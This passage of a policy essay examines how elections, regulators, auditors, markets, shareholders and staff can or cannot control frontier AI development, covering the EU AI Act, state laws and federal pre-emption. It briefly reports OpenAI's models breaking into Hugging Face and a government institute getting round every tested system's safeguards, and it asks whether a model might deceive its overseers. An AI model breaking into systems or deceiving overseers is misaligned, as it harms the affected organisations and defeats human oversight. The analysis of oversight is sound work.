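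Donors also cannot be sure that the candidates they support will back the policies they want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI regulation that its funders oppose. Gold noted that the network's early ad for a Texas candidate did not mention AI directly, so voters persuaded by it had expressed no view on AI policy. People who own or run frontier developers paid for much of the campaign on both sides, so the companies that an AI law would bind helped choose the legislators who would write it. This applies to Anthropic's money as much as to Brockman's, even if Anthropic is asking for stricter rules.

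### From a bill to a binding law

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive AI law in force in any large market. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when OpenAI's most capable model was GPT-3. ChatGPT was released halfway through the negotiations, and legislators then added duties for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had not covered. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. The Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to follow in August 2026. A week before the deadline, an amending law moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Technical standards were not ready, and companies had complained about the cost.

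The amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, which suggests that European institutions can act quickly when a deadline is close and the change eases the burden on industry. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so the delay matters less for frontier developers than it may seem.

New York's RAISE Act moved faster but lost more of its content. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to a California law. The June version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it sets far lower maximum fines. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state no power to stop a training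 run.

Federal politicians have meanwhile tried to override, or pre-empt, such state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican leaders next tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill, which Congress must pass. Kleinman objected in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos* that the two matters were unrelated. After that attempt failed, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, in a plan described in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Republican leaders considered adding the measure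 to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. In return, the largest developers would have had to undergo an independent audit every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and would bar new state duties only on risk transparency, outside audits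 and incident reports.

On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline that turned this limit into a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month. The revision is the clearest case so far of an election altering an AI bill, though the bill has not become law.

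The industry's argument for a single rulebook is partly democratic. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a strict law in New York or California can in effect govern Texans, who cannot vote there. The trade group CCIA emphasizes cost more, and estimates that pre-emption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The democratic argument is a good one for a federal law that sets standards, but it gives little support to an override that removes state rules without replacing them, as the ten-year ban would have done.

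| Measure | Proposed | Duties on developers or users apply | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months and 7 years 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Federal override of state laws | May 2025 | No statute by December 2026 | 1 year 7 months so far |

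OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the interval between its numbered generations fell from 29 months to 13. GPT-6.2 followed GPT-6 by eleven weeks. Even the RAISE Act took longer than the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6. A law can remain useful at this pace if it sets general duties and lets an agency fill in the details, but legislators who write specific limits into the text are likely to be regulating a model that its developer has already replaced.

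The next Congress will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Opponents of regulation could still block a bill in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes and therefore at least four Republicans, or through a veto by Trump. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

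### Whether laws hold, and whether voters can judge them

Some legal scholars doubt that any law can control advanced AI. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous systems fall outside the distinction between legal and illegal conduct because they are not legal persons and punishment does not deter them. He adds that companies cross borders more easily than regulators do, and that governments increasingly depend on these companies as suppliers.

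In his first argument, he confuses the system with its maker. A law on training applies to a company, whose directors fear fines and prison and whose data centres are on some state's territory. The argument is stronger once a developer has published a model or lost control of it, because there may then be nobody left to give orders to. His point about suppliers is harder to answer, because a government that runs its own offices on a company's models has a reason not to enforce the law against that company.

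The chain ends with voters judging the result, and AI makes this difficult. If a law prevents an accident, voters see nothing happen and have little reason to reward anyone for it. Voters may also have to judge a law before it takes effect. The members of the European Parliament who passed the AI Act in March 2024 faced voters that June, before any of its duties applied. Voters also need to know whom to blame. In the AP-NORC poll, two thirds of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party was better on the issue.

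### People without a vote

Elections can give control over a law only to the people who elect the legislature. The European Union has about 450 million inhabitants and the United States about 340 million, together roughly a tenth of humanity. Even if elections in both places worked perfectly, the other nine tenths would have no say in the laws passed there.

One reply is that a large market's rules spread beyond its borders, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. If a company wants European customers and finds it cheaper to make one product than two, it will follow European rules everywhere, and a user in Kenya will get the same protection as one in Belgium. Frontier models fit this account quite well in one respect, because training is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Europe. A European rule that changes how the developer trains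 its model therefore affects users everywhere.

Duties that apply only when a model is released are much easier to confine to one jurisdiction. In 2024, Meta released a version of its Llama model that could process images, but withheld it from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that reach the European market, so a company that used a model purely for its own research in California could largely avoid it.

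Even where the effect works, it protects foreigners without giving them control. The Kenyan user had no say in the AI Act and would have had none in a decision to weaken it. When Europe postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, people abroad who had hoped to benefit from them also had to wait.

### What a legislature could decide about the pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced in September, comes closest to putting the pause question to a legislature. It would stop development of the most advanced systems in the United States until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. Offenders would risk up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Congress plainly has the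 power to bind American developers in this way, but the bill faces political obstacles. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it long odds in the outgoing Congress, and in the new one it would still face Trump's veto.

An American pause would not stop developers in China. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence projects in other countries, which might slow them. But the day before its sponsors unveiled it, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

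Congress could instead pass a pause that took effect only once the president certified that China had adopted an equivalent one. This would suit the many Americans who want to slow AI down without losing ground to China, though a president who disliked the law could decline to certify. Together with a matching Chinese law, the pause would stop nearly all frontier training. Americans would have had a say in that result through their elections, but Chinese citizens would not, because they do not choose their national legislature in competitive elections. India's voters, the largest electorate in the world, could not have influenced either law.

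## Independent expert agencies

A legislature can state an aim for AI policy in law and give a body of specialists the power to pursue it and settle the details, as most governments do with medicines and air safety. This is delegation, which means handing a decision to an agent who acts for others and answers to them. Delegation does nothing for people outside the country, but it could help the law keep up with AI developers.

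### Why elected bodies delegate

The most obvious reason to give this work to an independent agency is expertise. Few legislators could judge whether a model's safeguards would withstand a skilled attacker, and an agency can hire people who could. An agency can also revise a testing rule without taking a bill through two chambers.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone put more weight on commitment. Politicians facing an election have reasons to break long-term promises, and the people who rely on them know it. A government may promise low inflation, then cut interest rates before an election to create a short boom. If firms and workers expect this, they raise prices and wages in advance, and inflation rises even if the government intended to keep its promise. The promise is easier to believe when ministers cannot instruct the central bank that sets the rates. A government might likewise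 promise to block any model that fails a safety test, then waive the rule because the model belongs to its leading company and a foreign rival is catching up. Developers who expected a waiver would spend less on passing the test.

Delegation brings a difficulty that economists call the principal-agent problem. The principal, here a legislature, hires an agent because the agent knows more. But the agent has aims of its own, such as a bigger budget or a later job in the industry, and the principal sees only part of what it does. An agency may report that it has examined a model thoroughly when its staff ran a few easy tests, and legislators may lack the knowledge to notice. The same problem arises again if the agency relies on private auditors. Legislatures have several usual remedies:

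- Mandate: the law states what the agency is for and what it may not do.
- Appointment: elected officials choose its heads and may be able to dismiss them.
- Reporting: the agency publishes its decisions and answers legislators' questions.
- Judicial review: a court can strike down decisions that exceed the agency's powers.
- Budget: the legislature can cut the agency's money.
- Override: a new law can reverse a decision or abolish the agency.

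The more freely politicians can use these remedies, the less credible their commitment to a policy becomes. If they can dismiss an agency's head at will, nobody can count on its rules outlasting the next election. But if they have no power over the agency, voters cannot control it through them. Majone compared the most independent agencies to trustees, who manage property under fixed terms and take no instructions from the person who handed it over.

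### A central bank and an AI regulator

The British government sets the Bank of England a target of 2 per cent inflation. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor has to write the finance minister an open letter explaining why. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, so the public can judge the bank's work without being able to direct it.

An AI regulator would have no such numerical target. It might have to decide whether to hold back a model that could speed up cancer research but also help someone build a biological weapon. Better tests could narrow the uncertainty about both effects, but the regulator would still have to decide how many delayed treatments to accept for a given reduction in risk. The public would also find it hard to judge the regulator, because ten years without a disaster could be due to skill or luck.

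Central banks and medicines regulators also make choices about values. Higher interest rates put some people out of work, and medicines regulators weigh benefits against harms without a single target. But a patient can refuse a new drug, whereas nobody can opt out of the largest risks from AI. Nuclear power is a closer comparison. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already faced. Engineers can estimate that risk because they know a good deal about how a reactor's parts fail. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of losing control of an AI model with similar confidence, so if a regulator set a numerical limit, people would mostly argue about the estimate instead.

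The case for delegation therefore remains strong on questions of fact, such as what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. Commitment is a good reason to delegate only where a legislature has already made a choice worth protecting. Majone thought agencies suited to policies that could leave everyone better off, and wanted elected bodies to keep decisions that take from some people to benefit others. A one-year pause would impose losses on some patients and investors to make everyone safer. By his standard, elected representatives should decide whether to pause, and an agency could then determine which training runs exceed the limit.

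### What the public agencies can do

An agency may have any of four separate powers: to test a model, to publish the results, to require the developer to change something, and to stop the model altogether. Only one of the three best-known public bodies has all four, and it can stop a model only within Europe.

| Body | Test | Publish | Require changes | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | With the developer's consent, or if the model is public | Yes | No | No |
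| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | With the developer's consent, or if the model is public | Yes | No | No |
| European Commission's AI Office | Yes, by compulsion if necessary | Yes, except for confidential material | Yes | Only on the EU market |

The British institute belongs to a government department, and the American centre to a standards agency within the Department of Commerce. In 2025, the American centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without its permission, because DeepSeek publishes them for anyone to download. Both bodies rely on agreements with developers to test models that the developers keep on their own servers. The British institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. Such a finding can embarrass a company and inform its customers, but the institute could not order anyone to fix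 or withdraw a model.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so it is not independent in the way a central bank is. The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. During that year, the office could receive information and discuss compliance with developers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the new powers, which include fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

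An investigation normally begins with a request for information. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if the Act's panel of independent scientists issues an alert about a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint outside experts and demand access to the source code. Refusing a request for information is an offence, and the rules apply regardless of where a company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers must also tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials can learn about a model before customers do.

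Even so, the AI Office could not order a worldwide pause, because the most it can do is remove a model from the European market. Companies also have better means than citizens of holding the Office to account. A company can appeal a fine in the EU's courts, but a citizen who thinks the Office too lenient would struggle to get a hearing there. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that is a drastic remedy for one bad decision about AI.

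### Private auditors

Illinois has given private firms part of the job of checking developers. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in the summer of 2026. The version passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid note-taking and require the work to take place on its premises. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials also receive the redacted version.

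The audit checks whether a company complies with the law, which mainly requires it to write a safety framework and follow it. An auditor can therefore catch a company breaking its own rules, but does not have to decide whether those rules are strict enough. A bad report also does not stop a company from offering a model. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and allowed only the state's attorney general to sue for them. In Europe, a company with $50 billion in revenue could face a maximum fine 500 times as large.

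Under the California law *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), a state agency must draw up criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", along with procedures for suspending them. Developers may hire one, but California does not require an audit. If somebody sues over harm from a model, the court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive.

Earlier drafts would have given these organisations a larger role. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that they would have certified models as safe and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. Courts would have presumed that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped both provisions. Certificates might have given developers a strong reason to submit to scrutiny, but they would also have made it harder for victims to win compensation if the certifier had been careless. CIO Dive reports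 that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity.

### Promises to admit outsiders

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on promises alone. The companies agreed to control the risks of their models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The government does not appoint the auditor, and the companies have not committed to a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company could therefore hire an undemanding auditor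 and still keep its word.

Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, which allows them to see more. An evaluator who works inside a company can notice a problem during training, months before an annual audit would find it. The flaws that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI also show the value of examining a company closely. But these evaluators have no power to delay a model, and a company that admits them voluntarily can ask them to leave.

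This dependence could affect what outsiders report. A public institute that tests models with developers' consent may soften its findings to keep access to the next model. Compulsory access removes that pressure, though European investigators would still need a developer's help to understand an unfamiliar system. Evaluators who rely on consent could partly protect themselves with contracts that, for instance, let them publish without the company's approval and require the company to announce when it ends their access.

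### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, which can happen without bribery. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them, and an official who hopes to work for one of those companies has a reason to stay on good terms with it. California's law requires working groups on standards to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

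OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and the state's House passed it unanimously, according to the Daily Herald. The companies' support is only weak evidence of regulatory capture. Companies sometimes welcome regulation that burdens smaller rivals, but this bill's audit duty applies only to large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic may have thought the bill was sensible, or easy enough to comply with.

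The way developers choose auditors is more worrying. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the findings, but the developer still picks the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent a second team to recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. Illinois could adopt the same system, but with so few developers and qualified auditors, random assignment might often repeat the same pairings.

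### When a president can dismiss the regulators

Independence from industry has limited use if politicians can remove any official who displeases them. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 precedent.

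The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of commissions without cause. The Supreme Court counted issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive power, which the president must control. A federal AI regulator that could forbid a training run would almost certainly exercise executive power too.

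Chief Justice John Roberts defended the result by arguing, in a passage that Texas Standard quotes, that officials the president can remove answer to the president, who answers to the people. This is a serious objection to Majone's trustees, because voters cannot remove a commissioner. But a presidential election covers hundreds of issues, and most voters rank AI well below the economy. A president who dismissed a regulator for blocking a donor's model might lose few votes over it.

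The Court was more protective of the central bank. In Trump v. Cook, decided the same day, Lisa Cook kept her seat on the Federal Reserve's board. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as upholding the board's protection because of its "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower decision, that the administration had failed to let Cook argue her case. A new AI agency would have no such tradition. The Slaughter ruling does not affect the European Commission or state officials in Illinois and California, which is one reason to keep more than one regulator.

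Congress also has other ways to limit a president's influence. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, and Congress can take back powers it has delegated, though Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that this might require a veto-proof majority. Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. The effect of such a rule depends on what happens when the agency does nothing. A deadlocked commission leaves developers free to continue if they may train until the regulator objects, but stops them if they need a licence first. Under a licensing system, a president's loyalists could not approve a model by themselves as long as the law counted vacant seats as votes against. However, a few stubborn commissioners could hold back a safe model for years.

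## Markets, companies and their customers

People influence AI companies by buying from them, investing in them and working for them, and they can stop doing so without a vote or a law. Nobody can dismiss a company's customers the way a president can dismiss a regulator. Markets also cross borders, so a user in India who has no say over American law can still cancel a subscription to an American model.

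The classic argument for relying on markets comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy needs, he argued, is scattered among people who each know about a particular idle machine or half-empty ship. No planning board could gather it all, but prices let people act on it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and thousands of users economise without being ordered to, although hardly any of them know about the mine. They would do the same if somebody had found a valuable new use for tin.

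A similar case can be made for AI. A hospital manager knows whether a model saves her nurses time, and a programmer knows which model breaks his code, so their purchases send money to useful products. Customers who distrust a developer can switch to a rival. Investors who expect lawsuits will pay less for the developer's shares, and insurers who expect accidents will charge it more, so carelessness costs it money. These pressures work continuously and need no central authority.

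Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might be best placed to use scientific knowledge. Whether a model would deceive its overseers is a scientific question, and the developer's own tests provide much of the evidence. If the developer keeps a worrying result secret, customers and insurers cannot respond to it.

### Votes in proportion to spending

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 customers, of whom ten spend $1,000 a month each and 990 spend $5 each. Those ten are one per cent of the customers but account for about 67 per cent of the spending. If they want a model that works with less supervision and the other 990 want a more cautious one, the company has a strong reason to side with the ten. People who cannot afford the product have no influence as customers.

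Defenders of markets can fairly reply that a second company could sell the cautious model to the 990. The economist Milton Friedman compared a market to a vote in which everyone gets the colour of tie they chose, whereas the losers of an election must live with the majority's choice. This reasoning works for ties and for many features of AI products, because different people can have different ones. It doesn't work for a worldwide pause, because everyone has to live with the result whether or not the pause happens.

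### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the choice that caused it. Suppose an AI product is worth $10 billion to its buyers, but selling it imposes an expected loss of $2 on each of 8 billion other people, perhaps because criminals might use it to attack payment systems. Their expected losses total $16 billion, so even if the product cost nothing to make, the world would be $6 billion worse off in expectation. The company will still sell it, because buyers will pay for it and the company bears none of the $16 billion loss.

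In principle, the losers could pool their money and pay the company to stop. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that such bargains would deal with externalities if bargaining were free. But collecting $2 from each of 8 billion people would be hugely expensive, and everyone would have a reason to let others pay. Counting losses in dollars also understates the harm to the poor, because $2 is most of a day's income for someone in extreme poverty.

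A conscientious company could refuse to sell the product, but a rival could then sell something similar to the same buyers. Users of AI change products quickly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market at 69.1 per cent in January 2025 and 45.3 per cent a year later. Fortune (2026) cites data from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that Google's Gemini rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent over about the same period, and Elon Musk's Grok from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent. OpenAI lost that share while releasing new models as fast as it could. If it had stopped for a year while its rivals kept training, it would probably have lost much more.

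Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone slowed down. That may be too pessimistic, because a developer that fears a catastrophe might prefer to slow down as long as its rivals did too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is easier to solve because the players need proof that the others have slowed down, but little threat of punishment. A leading company can also slow the field somewhat by itself if its rivals depend on copying its models. Neither possibility helps much if even one capable developer thinks the danger is exaggerated.

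### Customers who leave

The QuitGPT campaign is the best recent evidence of what customers can achieve by leaving. Young American activists began it in January 2026, largely because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to President Trump's super PAC. By mid-February, 17,000 people had signed up, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*.

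The campaign grew at the end of February. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI agreed to its own Pentagon contract. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. Anthropic's Claude rose to first place in Apple's American App Store.

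The effect on OpenAI's business was much smaller than those figures suggest. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell only 2 per cent from the previous week, and its mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants, but KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) shows that the count included people who had only pledged to leave or shared a post. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3 per cent of its 900 million weekly users.

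*Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by 3 March OpenAI was amending its contract to ban intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and to exclude the Pentagon's intelligence agencies unless the parties agreed a further change. Customers may have contributed to this, but OpenAI's own researchers were also criticising the deal in public, and the company had more to fear from losing them than from losing customers. Legal experts questioned whether anyone could enforce the new terms, which did not address autonomous weapons.

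The Pentagon contract's terms protect only Americans. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, had cancelled his subscription earlier over Brockman's donation. No matter how many Singaporeans had done the same, the contract would still not have restricted surveillance of them.

Many of the people who left also appear to have gone to Anthropic, whose revenue funds frontier training too. Customers can reward the developer they dislike least, but they cannot use a purchase to signal that they want all developers to stop. Someone who gives up AI altogether comes closest to sending that signal, but loses a useful tool without noticeably slowing any developer.

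### Shareholders

Investors have more money at stake than subscribers, and some have good reason to care about the harm a company does to others. A pension fund invested across the whole stock market owns shares in AI developers and also in the banks and hospitals that an AI-assisted attack might damage. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) describes a coalition of investors managing $1.15 trillion that asked Google's parent company, Alphabet, how it monitors governments' use of its AI and cloud services.

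At Alphabet, however, the founders can outvote everyone else. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B makes up 6.9 per cent of the shares and 58.9 per cent of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how the other shareholders voted by assuming that every Class B share sided with the board:

| Shareholder proposal, June 2026 | Official support | Estimated support without Class B |
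|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |

The founders' votes therefore blocked equal voting rights, but the AI proposals would have failed even without those votes. Outside investors wanted more power over the company, but most chose not to use the votes they already had to restrict its AI work. BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026) reports a similar result at the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, where the group behind the responsible AI proposal estimated that 26.7 per cent of independent shareholders had supported it.

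Average shareholder support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also fell, from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks shareholders are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy, so some of the decline may reflect weaker proposals. But even the successful proposals would mainly have produced reports, and shareholders who expect to profit from faster AI development have little reason to vote for slower training.

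### Courts and insurers

Liability law can internalize an externality by making a company pay for the harm it causes. This works best when the victims are identifiable and the company can afford to pay. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. A settlement that large is a serious incentive to obtain training data lawfully.

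Liability works much less well for catastrophes, and nobody could enforce it after one that killed everyone. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. If its developer is worth $1 trillion, the owners cannot lose more than that, so the risk costs them only $100 million a year in expectation. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $900 million.

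Insurance cannot fill this gap alone, because insurers also have limited capital. It can still help with smaller risks, since an insurer may inspect a customer's safeguards and charge less for better ones. In late 2025, however, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. They had too few past losses to price the risk, and one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once.

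Governments can change these incentives. American law makes the operators of nuclear reactors buy private insurance and pay into a common fund after a large accident, in return for a cap on their liability. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller AI cases where the same conduct risked a catastrophe too large to compensate, so that developers would pay for that risk before a catastrophe happened. Either approach would bring what developers pay closer to the risk they create, but a legislature or court would have to adopt it first. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, although the EU's revised product liability rules do cover software.

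### Companies designed to resist their investors

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual structures so that profit would not decide everything. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the new company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits on questions of safety. Both attorneys general are elected, so voters in the two states have a little indirect influence over OpenAI.

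Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its board. The trustees also choose their own successors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

These structures can protect a cautious decision from impatient investors, but they give the public almost no control. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a wider benefit. In Delaware, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce that duty. Someone harmed by a model would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

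OpenAI's structure failed its most public test in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board used its clear legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive but could not keep him out. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Many of them were about to sell shares in the company, so they had a financial interest in the outcome as well as loyalty to Altman. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

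### Staff, and "Pacing the Frontier"

Staff can win concessions because few people know how to train a frontier model. OpenAI's employees helped stop Brockman's second donation against Alex Bores. During the Pentagon dispute, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School complained that the companies had instead let the government play them off against one another.

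On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories by 2 August. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warned that developers might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

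*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these workers signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI, so that a slowdown would be possible if it became necessary. They did not ask their employers to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further than the statement and said that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

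Chief executives and chief scientists signed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, so it is hard to call it pressure from below. It is better evidence about the limits of markets, because its signatories have more influence over AI companies than almost any customer or shareholder, and they concluded that they needed a government. Five weeks later, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI made the opposite request, calling on developers to work together in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

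Developers could in theory agree on limits without a law. But an agreement among rivals to restrict what they make can also protect their profits, which is why competition law usually forbids it. Hayek described planning by organised industries as a halfway house between central planning and competition, "or, in other words, monopoly", and said few people like it when they see it. An agreement on the pace of development might still be worth having, but it would leave everyone else dependent on a cartel's judgment of how much risk to accept.

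### Whether companies can speak for the public

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that companies lack the right kind of authority to make AI governance democratic. Companies have epistemic authority when others trust them to judge what counts as knowledge about AI, and market authority when their economic power lets them influence decisions. Charities and campaign groups may have moral authority because they pursue aims that people generally admire, but none of these three kinds of authority gives its holder permission to decide for others.

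In their terms, a democratic agent makes policy on behalf of people who have authorised it. People can do this directly, as European voters do when they elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, when a body they elected delegates a task. The Red Cross has an indirect mandate, because states gave it a role in monitoring the laws of war under the Geneva Conventions. Nobody has authorised OpenAI or Anthropic to set AI policy for the world. Customers who pay for a chatbot don't give that authorisation either, because they are agreeing to buy a service and cannot consent on behalf of other people.

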